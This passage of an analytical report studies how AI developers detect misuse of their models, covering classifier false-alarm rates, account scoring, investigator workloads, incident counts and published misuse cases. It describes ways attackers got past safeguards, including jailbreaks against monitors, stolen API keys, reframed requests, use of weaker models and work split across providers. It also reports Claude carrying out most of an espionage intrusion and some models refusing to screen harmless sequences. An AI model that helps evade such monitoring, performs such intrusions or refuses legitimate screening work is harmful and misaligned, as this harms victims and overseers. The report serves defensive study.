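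The second check should therefore use different evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that does this. A probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, scores every exchange as the model writes, and a separate AI model reads any exchange that scores high. On red-teamers' attempts to obtain information about weapons, the scores of the probe and the separate model were less closely related than those of two separate models, and the combination blocked more attacks. Because the comparison used only attempted attacks, it provides evidence about attacks that both checks miss, but not about how often both would flag the same innocent researcher. OpenAI similarly trains its models' refusals separately from its monitoring programs, to "decorrelate our safeguards".

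Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside live traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would be flagged for refusal. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the system's specificity per query must be about 99.95% or better.

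Another organisation's records can provide more independent evidence than a second look at the same conversation. Suppose a DNA synthesis company has concerns about half of the remaining attackers but only one in 1,000 of the remaining harmless users. Comparing the lists would identify about 45 attackers and one harmless user. Requiring both signals would drop the other 44 attackers, so it makes more sense to use the match to decide whom to investigate first.

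Developers often give the second reading to an AI model, but some general-purpose models refuse to assess some cases. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes tests in which researchers asked models to screen 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, assessed all 200. A person or another program has to assess each case that a model refuses.

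### Scoring accounts instead of messages

A low false-alarm rate per message can still produce many suspect accounts. If a program wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and each of the 100 million account holders sends 200 messages a month, about 18 million accounts will have at least one flag by the end of the month.

If the developer instead waited until an account had five flags, only about 200 harmless accounts would reach that number by chance. An attacker who sent 20 harmful requests, half of which the program recognised, would almost certainly reach it. The developer would then find 99 of the 100 attackers, and nearly a third of its alarms would be real.

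However, a classifier is more likely to flag some harmless users than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's system wrongly flagged 1.5% of general chemistry questions but 26% of much harder ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million accounts belong to specialists and that the program flags a tenth of their messages. Nearly all of these specialists would exceed five flags within the month, and the share of alarms that are real would fall from nearly a third to about 1%. Vetting these users in advance would remove many of them from the queue, although an attacker with a real laboratory job might pass the vetting too.

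OpenAI already escalates accounts that reach set risk thresholds, first to automated review and in some cases to a person. The company calls enforcement by account "a coarse tool". It can also miss an attacker who uses several accounts, unless the developer links the accounts and scores them as a group.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long a defender should wait before acting on a signal about a user. They are a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless. For AI misuse, the right wait depends on what the user could do in the meantime. Waiting for five flags may be sensible for vague questions about bacteria but much too slow for a model that is already inside someone's network.

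### Why test results flatter the alarms

Published test results can make alarms look much more reliable than they would be in use. The prototype in *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) blocked 60% of harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones, and 90% of the requests it blocked were harmful. By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that about half of the test requests were harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, only about 0.9% of the requests it blocked would be harmful. The monitor for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, caught 84% of the dangerous content on difficult biology prompts, and 65% of its alarms were correct. That 65% may also overstate its reliability in ordinary traffic, where dangerous content is much rarer, although harmless conversations are also easier to recognise there.

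Stricter safeguards can make each alarm less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the model with its safeguards on. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals would concern a harmful request, but under 2% of GPT-6 Astra's. The change may be worthwhile if refusals only block requests, since a mistaken refusal does the user little harm, but it would not be if each refusal also started an investigation.

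### From alarms to working hours

A team's daily workload is the number of alarms a day multiplied by the hours each one takes. In the table below, the alarms from the 100 million accounts come in over a year and each takes two hours.

| Screening method | Attackers flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Alarms that are real | Alarms a day | Hours of work a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screen alone | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 274 | 548 |
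| With a second check that shares some mistakes | 89 | 10,800 | 0.8% | 30 | 60 |
| With an independent second check | 89 | 1,000 | 8% | 3 | 6 |

If each alarm takes two hours to investigate, the alarms from the first screen alone would keep 69 people busy for eight hours every day of the year. With an independent second check, one person would be enough. Two hours is probably too little for the hardest cases, such as finding out whether someone abroad really works on vaccines.

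A team also needs spare capacity, because cases that arrive while it is busy have to wait. If alarms arrive at random, vary widely in length and go to a single investigator in order of arrival, the average wait before work starts is

W = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

where λ is the number of alarms a day and μ the number the investigator can finish in a day. At two hours each, μ is four. With three alarms a day, a case waits three quarters of a day on average. With 3.8 alarms a day, it waits 4.75 days, or 114 hours. About a quarter more alarms makes the wait more than six times as long, and longer than the 90 hours that the hospital company had in the first section's example. At five alarms a day the investigator never catches up. The backlog grows by one case a day, and after a month a new case waits over a week.

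This waiting happens between alarm and verification, so a screen that raises alarms sooner can still delay action if it also raises many more of them. Investigators can shorten the wait for real cases by taking the most worrying alarms first, if they rank them well. They also have to plan for bursts. If a new model changes what people ask and alarms double for a week, a team staffed for an average week will still be working through them long afterwards.

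### Estimating the cases that nobody saw

In the example, the first screen misses one attacker and the second check drops ten more. Nobody knows these numbers for a real system, because there is no complete list of attackers to compare with the alarms. Developers measure sensitivity on test cases instead. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult set. OpenAI drew the cases from real conversations, its own investigations and invented examples, so the set is unlikely to cover kinds of misuse that nobody there has thought of.

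Attackers also adapt, unlike a fixed set of cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the same safeguards in several rounds. Each time, it found, often within hours, jailbreaks (prompts that get past safeguards) that worked across many cybersecurity tasks. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, which an outsider could not. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

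Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, estimates the total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. A biologist marks some fish, returns them to the lake, catches a second batch and counts how many carry a mark. If n₁ is the number in the first batch, n₂ the number in the second and m the number in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Epidemiologists use the same calculation to correct disease counts. McCarty and co-authors described such corrections in a 1993 paper. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper among the methods that could help count harm from AI.

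Suppose that developers find 60 cases of serious misuse in a year and victims find 40, with six cases on both lists. Developers then found 15% of the victims' cases. If they also found 15% of all cases, there were 400 in total, of which the two groups together found 94 and missed 306. This estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is so small. With four shared cases it would be 600, and with nine about 270.

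The method also requires the lists to be independent, so that a case on one is no more or less likely to be on the other. Developers break this condition whenever they warn a victim. Suppose the true total is 400 and developers alert six more victims, who add those cases to their list. The victims now have 46 cases, 12 of them shared, and the estimate falls to 230. The estimate would instead rise to 740 if developers had stopped three of the six shared attacks before the victims noticed anything, leaving the victims with 37 cases, three of them shared. Clerks also inflate the estimate when they fail to recognise the same case on both lists, which could easily happen because a developer knows an account while a victim knows an internet address.

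The estimate leaves out cases that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as those where the attacker runs an open-weight model and the victim never learns that AI was involved. A third list, perhaps from the police or insurers, would let statisticians test whether the other two are linked, but it might miss the same attacks.

### Planting test cases

A more direct way to measure misses is to plant test cases among real ones, as researchers did with simulated outbreaks. Before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI did this by sending two days of its red-teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. The process queued every red-teamer who was active in those two days for human review, and staff banned their accounts.

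A process that catches everyone in a small test may still miss many attackers. Sixteen specialists took part in the red-teaming campaign for biological risks. Even if all 16 had been active during those two days, a process that misses 17% of attackers would still catch all of them about one time in 20. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a tester has to plant about 60 cases, and the staff have to find every one. Red-teamers trying to get as much as they can out of a model are probably also easier to spot than an attacker who asks one careful question a week.

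A government could ask for test cases that are slower, less conspicuous and spread over several accounts, and not tell the reviewers when they will occur. Each planted case has a known starting time, so the exercise would also measure the delay at every stage. It would miss any misuse that the case writers failed to imagine. Capture-recapture can partly correct for this because it uses real attacks.

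### Why public incident counts mislead

Governments without such measurements may fall back on public databases of AI incidents, which rely mainly on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that incident counts can rise because of more reporting, more use of AI, or more harm per use. Only a rise in harm per use means the systems have become more dangerous.

They examined two databases. The AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers' submissions and human editors, had 1,460 incidents. The Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI models to sort news articles and had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor may list one event more than once if articles about it appear more than four days apart. It also records possible future harm, so a product launch can add to the total. Two of its entries from 2026 are *OpenAI Launches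 GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* and *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns*.

A case study on chatbots and self-harm shows how large the distortion can be. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one incident remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They then used company figures and surveys to estimate how many conversations in the United States went badly, meaning that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Their estimate rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the total number of conversations in which users sought help with thoughts of self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers had only medium confidence in these estimates, which apply OpenAI's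 figures to every company's chatbot.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to count. An incident appears in a database only if someone detects it, recognises AI's part in it, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. If half of the remaining cases got through each of these six steps, fewer than 2% would appear. Mengesha and colleagues add that governments may suppress reports of terrorism for national security reasons, and that failed attacks go unreported.

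Researchers who tried to establish whether AI-enabled breaches at large financial companies were increasing had to classify the trend as unknown. The AI Incident Database had one matching entry for the first year and two for the second. Verizon's annual data breach reports showed breaches falling from 117 to 50 at large financial companies but rising from 927 to 1,300 across the whole sector. The researchers attributed the fall to chance and to changes in which organisations supplied Verizon with data.

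Developers have better data. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Verizon's 2026 report drew on 793 confirmed malicious users whom Anthropic identified in the year to February 2026. Such a list could supply n₁ in a capture-recapture estimate. But the researchers found no source that records how far AI was involved in each breach, at least for the financial sector, so nothing yet supplies n₂ or m.

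## What can AI developers see, and how long do they take to act?

When someone uses a hosted model to plan an attack, the developer normally records the first harmful request as soon as it arrives. In the cases developers have published, noticing the record and acting on it took anywhere from a few moments, when a program blocked a request, to several weeks or more.

### How a developer finds misuse

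Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a team that investigates misuse. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the team gets its leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources.

Detection tools include classifiers, which are programs that score requests and answers as they pass. A classifier can block a request at once, and the block can start an investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a biology classifier blocked a grant application for virus research in May 2026. Although the classifier had blocked every related exchange, staff investigated further because the content and a link to a military research institute worried them. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

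Other misuse becomes visible only when someone reads many conversations together. In the same report, Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who asked Claude for help with price requests, tender documents and supplier searches. Each request looked mundane, but together they showed an effort to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls. Investigators also look for technical links between accounts, which is how they connected one of the biology cases to a group of accounts the company had already banned.

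Investigators then try to work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. This is slow for people to do alone, and Anthropic's team now uses Claude to go through the data.

Outsiders sometimes notice misuse first. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a lead from the messaging company WhatsApp. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. In another case, OpenAI (2025) connected accounts developing malicious software to Russian-speaking criminals because it saw them posting evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. A tip suggests that the developer's own monitoring had not yet flagged the activity, or that nobody had acted on the flag, so the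 delay before the developer responds also includes the time the outsider took to detect and report the misuse.

Once the staff are satisfied that the misuse is real, they usually ban the accounts, adjust the classifiers and share what they know with other companies, authorities and sometimes the victims. An early ban stops some of the harm, but it warns the attackers, who may then abandon accounts that the investigators have not yet found.

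### Ten days in September 2025

The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is one of the few cases in which a developer has said how long its investigation took. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a programming tool, to attack about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second.

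Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It published its account on 13 November, about two months after detection.

The ten days measure how long Anthropic took to understand the whole campaign. It probably banned some of the attackers' accounts well before the ten days ended, without waiting to finish verifying. But Anthropic gave no date for the first harmful request, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attackers had been at work for days or months by mid-September. That earlier part of the delay matters most to a victim. Organisations that Anthropic did not contact directly had to wait for the public report.

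This case should also have been one of the easier ones to notice, because Claude carried out most of the intrusion itself, at several requests a second, which is faster than a person can type. But many ordinary customers connect Claude to software that sends requests just as fast.

### Attackers with other people's keys

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In at least three of the cyber cases, the attackers used stolen API keys, which are long passwords that let a customer's software use the model at the customer's expense. For two of these cases, Anthropic reported how long the attackers used the stolen keys.

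Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data in bulk and demanding payment not to publish it, took such keys from organisations they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed another company's identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit organisation. In another part of their activity, an intrusion took only about three hours to go from one stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems.

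A lone French-speaking hacker with political aims attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The campaign lasted a month and ran entirely on stolen keys. The attacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14, or about one every two days.

Anthropic did not say why the attackers stopped using the key after about three weeks. Its own alarms may have prompted it to block the key, the rightful owner may have cancelled it, or the attackers may have moved on. In any of these cases, nobody cut the key off for about three weeks, so effective action came at least that long after the first harmful request.

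A stolen API key is hard to spot because the thief's requests appear under a legitimate customer's name and mix with that customer's normal traffic. Scoring whole accounts greatly reduces false alarms when each account has one user, but it works less well here. Ten suspicious requests stand out in an account with 200 messages a month but not in one with 2 million. The key's owner may have a better chance than the developer of noticing the theft, for example from an unexpectedly large bill.

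### Five biology cases

In the same report, Anthropic published five cases of biological research, which it believed no private company had done before. It withheld the names of institutions and countries and did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

The case that began with the blocked grant application involved research on changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape immunity. Such research can help design vaccines, but it can also make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic finished its investigation in May 2026, banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, and told other AI companies and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

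Also in May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on the company's stronger models block such work, so the researcher had used only older and weaker ones. Anthropic judged that Claude had provided mainly clerical help and that the research was at a very early stage, but weeks of planning had passed before anyone at the company knew.

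Speed was the problem in the third case. A reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, to draft in about an hour a complete grant application on viruses related to smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. A human reviewer is unlikely to catch a task this short while it is under way, so a developer has to decide beforehand who may use the model for it.

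The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and the classifiers hardly interfered. One of them wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and asked it to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague. The reports suggest this work had continued for months. Anthropic banned both researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from places where the company does not offer it. A researcher doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule.

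Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and an unspecified number had notable dual-use potential. The search started from the institution rather than the wording of each request, so it could find work that no classifier would flag. It also depended on stored records, and an effort that began early in the period could have been a month old when staff found it.

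### Why reading the content is not enough

Suppose a vaccine researcher and a weapons developer send exactly the same question. A classifier that reads only the text must give both the same score. For that question the sensitivity s equals the false-alarm rate 1 − c, and the formula for positive predictive value reduces to the base rate p:

PPV = sp / (sp + s(1 − p)) = p

When attackers and vaccine researchers ask the same question, staff learn nothing new about intent from an alarm. If one in 10,000 people who ask the question means harm, one in 10,000 alarms is real, however well the classifier recognises the question. A stricter classifier would block more vaccine researchers without blocking more attackers.

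Information about users can separate those who mean harm from others who ask the same question. If people who mean harm are 20 times as likely as others to hide their identity, about one in 500 users who ask the question and hide their identity means harm. A second, unrelated sign of the same strength raises the share to about one in 25. That is high enough for an investigator to look at each case, but far too low to assume guilt.

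Anthropic designed its biology classifier to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons. Users who openly state a harmful aim tend to be less sophisticated. A skilled scientist can describe almost any dangerous project as work on treatment or defence, and may even believe it. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

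Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only through programmes for verified users, and only if it stores enough data to recognise misuse. Verification would probably have stopped the reseller's customers. It would help less with someone like the bird flu researcher, who worked at a credible institution. A developer can confirm that a laboratory exists and employs the applicant, but a private company is poorly placed to judge what a foreign government wants from that laboratory.

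### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI's recent reports contain few dates, and most concern other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that were used to write social media posts about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI did not say when it found or banned them. It dated the Cambodian fraud case only to "earlier this year". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in October the company announced bans on accounts linked to two propaganda campaigns.

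Only one report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, gives a start date. It describes an effort to extract the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, probably to help train another model. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July, so detection and disruption together took less than three months.

Google can see more than a company that monitors only its own model, because it draws on its threat research and on Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for other organisations, as well as on use of its Gemini models. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the company found a program that criminals planned to use to attack many organisations at once through an unknown software flaw. Google warned the maker of the software and may have prevented the attack. From the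 style of the code, Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped to write it, but did not think that the model was Gemini. It therefore detected the misuse of another developer's model without seeing any conversations with that model.

Google did not date that discovery. It also described a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts about known software flaws, again without saying when it noticed or what it did next. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents, consistent with Anthropic's findings. The missing dates matter more if this shift speeds up attacks.

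### What the published dates add up to

The table below lists the timings. An empty cell means the developer gave no date. Because developers rarely give start dates, the last two rows go beyond cyber and biological misuse. One covers OpenAI's model-copying case, and the other covers freelance programmers in Russia who used Claude to build software for a swarm of armed drones.

| Case | Source | First known activity | Detection | Ban or other action | Notification | Reported length of use |
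|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations | Anthropic | | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | Over the same ten days; public on 13 November | |
| Data thieves with a stolen key | Anthropic | | | | | About three weeks |
| Hacktivist with stolen keys | Anthropic | Spring 2026 | | | | A month |
| Platform for virus researchers | Anthropic | | May 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026 | |
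| Bird flu researcher | Anthropic | | May 2026 | | | Several weeks |
| Reseller's account used for a grant application | Anthropic | | | | | Days |
| Venom researcher | Anthropic | | | May 2026 | | |
| Toxin researcher | Anthropic | | | May 2026 | | |
| Drone swarm software | Anthropic | Mid-May 2026 | By end of August 2026 | By end of August 2026 | | |
| Copying of model reasoning | OpenAI | First week of July 2026 | By 30 September 2026 | By 30 September 2026 | Public on 30 September | |

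No case has an exact date in every column, so the dates give only a lower or upper limit on the total delay. The delay was at least several weeks in the stolen keys and bird flu research cases, at most about 15 weeks in the drone case, and at most about 13 weeks in the model-copying case.

Three weeks is more than five times the 90 hours the hospital company had in the first section's example. A developer that slow would be no help against a fast intrusion, but it might still interrupt biological research that takes many months. The table leaves out requests that a classifier blocked and nobody pursued, which may be the great majority. It shows how long misuse lasts when it gets past that first check, or when a block leads to a larger investigation. The time victims take to notice an intruder is a separate measurement.

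### After the ban

Banned users can return by opening new accounts. The operator of the virus researchers' platform was back within days and, within weeks, was developing it further with new consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accused of copying Claude's reasoning, but said the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. US security agencies have seen similar behaviour. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, some of the companies named in a government advisory switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

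Suppose each account lasts three weeks before the developer bans it, and the operator needs three days to get a new one. The operator then has access for 21 days out of every 24, or 88% of the time. Cutting detection time from three weeks to three days would lower this to 50%. Making new accounts take three weeks to get would have the same effect, even if detection still took three weeks. Checks on who may open an account can therefore reduce access as much as a large improvement in monitoring, though they also inconvenience every honest customer.

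Bans also cannot take back what a user has already received. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran without Claude or any internet service.

### What developers cannot see

Open-weight models are the largest gap in visibility, because their developers have no record of their use. The best of them are now some months behind the best closed models, though the exact lag depends on the task. A developer that can monitor the use of a dangerous new capability today may therefore have only months before others can use something similar unobserved. An attacker who needs only the capabilities of last year's models can already get them from open-weight models. OpenAI has reported that a Chinese programme of covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight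 models. Some users combine open-weight and closed models. One China-based researcher in Anthropic's report built targeting software with Claude and connected it to a model on an internal network.

Resellers hide individual users from the developer, which sees one account where there may be a dozen people, most of them harmless. Banning that account cuts off all of them. Sometimes even the user does not know which model is answering. Anthropic accused two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, it counted almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers. A foreign authority that asked Anthropic who had sent one of these requests might get only the details of a fraudulent account.

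Some business customers use services that keep no record of requests or answers, often for good privacy reasons. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators who become suspicious later have no earlier conversations to read, and a search like Anthropic's 30-day sweep would find nothing. Users of the virus researchers' platform continued to reach Claude through such services after the bans.

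Work may also be split between companies. The same platform's developer arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic would then see the harmless part of the project and the competitor would see the rest, and neither would know what the whole project was for. In Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said that investigators get "just a glimpse" of such operations. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. In several of these cases, companies told each other what they had found, but generally after an investigation, when one of them already understood its own part.

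### The 832 banned accounts

A larger set of cases could show what is typical. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

About two thirds of the accounts, 560, had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Over the year, use shifted from breaking into networks towards what attackers do once inside. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second.

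Investigators who rank alarms by the number of techniques a user employed could leave the most serious cases waiting behind less important ones. In the study, the least skilled users employed about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the count barely separates them. The espionage group of 2025 used 30, which was comparable to many medium-risk users, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out because it had built a system that let Claude carry out one stage after another with little human input.

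The 832 accounts were some of those Anthropic banned that year, and it did not say how many it banned in total. It chose these accounts because it had enough detail to assess the users' techniques. An account banned after its first request leaves little to assess, so the sample probably leans towards users who lasted longer and did more. The rise from 33% to 56% may partly reflect better detection of serious attackers, or a change in which accounts left enough detail. Attackers may also have become more dangerous, as Anthropic believes.

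The study contains no detection times. The company presumably knows when it banned each account and could find the first harmful request in most of them. The median of the 832 intervals from first harmful request to ban would measure delay far better than the table above.

### Evidence that developers choose

Every case in this section became public because a company chose to publish it. Anthropic said its cases were the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. This selection can make delays look longer or shorter than they usually are. Published cases may have lasted longer than most because longer operations do more, which gives companies more to write about. But undiscovered operations can't appear in reports, and some of those may have lasted the longest.

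Companies also have an interest in what they publish. A report in which the developer stopped every operation reassures customers. Anthropic's accusations of copying concern its commercial rivals, and one of the two campaigns in OpenAI's June report had links to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI. These interests don't make the reports untrue, and outsiders have confirmed parts of them. For instance, Microsoft had already described one of the methods that Anthropic attributed to a Russian espionage group. But outside confirmation is more likely once an attack has reached a victim, and is mostly lacking for plans that never got that far.

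The developer is often the only outsider able to see those plans. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally learned about foreign weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, which can take years. Anthropic could see the Yemeni group return to Claude within hours of an apparently failed rocket test to work out what had gone wrong. Hardly anyone else outside the group could have known as much so soon. Ignoring such evidence because a company selected it would mean losing the earliest warning available.

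The selected cases are good evidence that developers can sometimes see a plan early, but they don't reliably indicate how often this happens or how long it usually takes. A government could learn much more from a random sample of serious bans, with the date of the first harmful request and of each later step, even without the users' names. Developers already hold most of these dates, though they may not be legally required to share them.

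## How long do AI-enabled cyberattacks go unnoticed?

Companies that investigate cyberattacks publish annual figures on how long intruders went unnoticed by their victims. The best-known figures combine attacks with and without AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how long AI-enabled attacks go unnoticed.

### Fourteen days in Mandiant's cases

In the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs, whom Mandiant counts as intruders. The overall median was much higher in 2015, at 146 days, according to Fixed Intel, a security news site.

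The victim's own staff found the first evidence in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outsider told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in the other 14%. The median dwell time was nine days when staff found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider reported it. Outsiders can report only intrusions that the victim's staff have not yet found, so the longer dwell time does not necessarily mean that outsiders are slower.

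In ransomware cases, the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time, slightly more often than staff found them (41%). A ransom note ends the dwell time by alerting the victim, so a short dwell time can mean that the attacker finished quickly. Some of the fall in dwell times since 2015 may therefore come from attackers who announce themselves. *Ransomware victims spot attacks only after data theft* (Tarre, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,800 security and IT leaders at large organisations by ExtraHop, a company that sells network monitoring. It found that 49% of ransomware victims had noticed the attack only after the attackers had stolen data.

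Mandiant's cases come from organisations that learned of an intrusion and called in a specialist company, so they are not a national sample. They leave out victims that never noticed an intrusion, and those that handled one themselves, such as a small clinic that wiped its computers and carried on. If 40 of every 100 intrusions were never found, the median dwell time for all 100 would be one that only 10 of the 60 known cases exceed, which could easily be months.

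Other companies' cases can show the opposite trend. Mandiant found that email phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files) fell from 14% of first entries in 2024 to 6% in 2025. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that phishing rose from 7% of Microsoft's incidents in its 2025 reporting year to 23% in its 2026 reporting year. The two companies' reporting periods, definitions and customers differ.

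Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening*, say that organisations take an average of eight months to identify and contain a data breach. That figure includes the time taken to contain a breach after detecting it, and a few very long cases raise an average much more than they raise a median.

### How fast the attackers work

Two criminal groups often share the work of an attack. The first breaks in, and the second steals or locks the data. The median time between the break-in and the second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Groups that break in used to sell their access on underground markets, but many now work directly with a partner and install the partner's tools during the break-in.

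The second group may not use its access for days. But a security team can no longer count on having several hours to remove the first group's malware, which often looks minor, before the more dangerous second group has access. Mandiant advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority, but that would lengthen the queue of urgent alerts. It is more practical to let a program immediately disconnect only the affected machine, and to accept that it will sometimes disconnect a harmless one.

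The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which normally means the time between an intruder's first entry and first move to another machine. *How Faster Cyber-Attacks Are Reshaping Cybersecurity Strategy* (Palmer, 2026) gives the company's yearly averages but describes them as the time until the intruder leaves.

| Year | Average breakout time | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
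| 2022 | 84 minutes | |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. The two figures come from different companies' cases, but differences between those cases could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

AI does not explain most of this acceleration. The hand-off became faster because criminals changed how they cooperate, and breakout time was already falling by about 25% a year before attackers had capable AI agents. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Palmer that intruders increasingly log in with stolen passwords instead of hacking in, and that little stops them after that. AI may have contributed to the larger fall in 2025, but the averages cannot show how much.

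### What the median hides

If ten intrusions lasted 1, 1, 2, 3, 9, 19, 60, 122, 122 and 393 days, the average is 73 days and the median is 14, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. If AI then let the four fastest attackers finish in half the time and the four slowest stay hidden for twice as long, the median would still be 14 days, even though eight of the ten durations had changed.

Real cases vary at least as widely. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access to a network, lasted an average of 393 days. Espionage groups install it on routers and similar devices that cannot run ordinary security software. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, describes a clear split between criminals who want immediate impact and spies who want to stay in the network.

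The median also depends on the mix of cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024, and Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and the North Korean workers. Defenders may therefore have found each kind of intruder at least as quickly as before.

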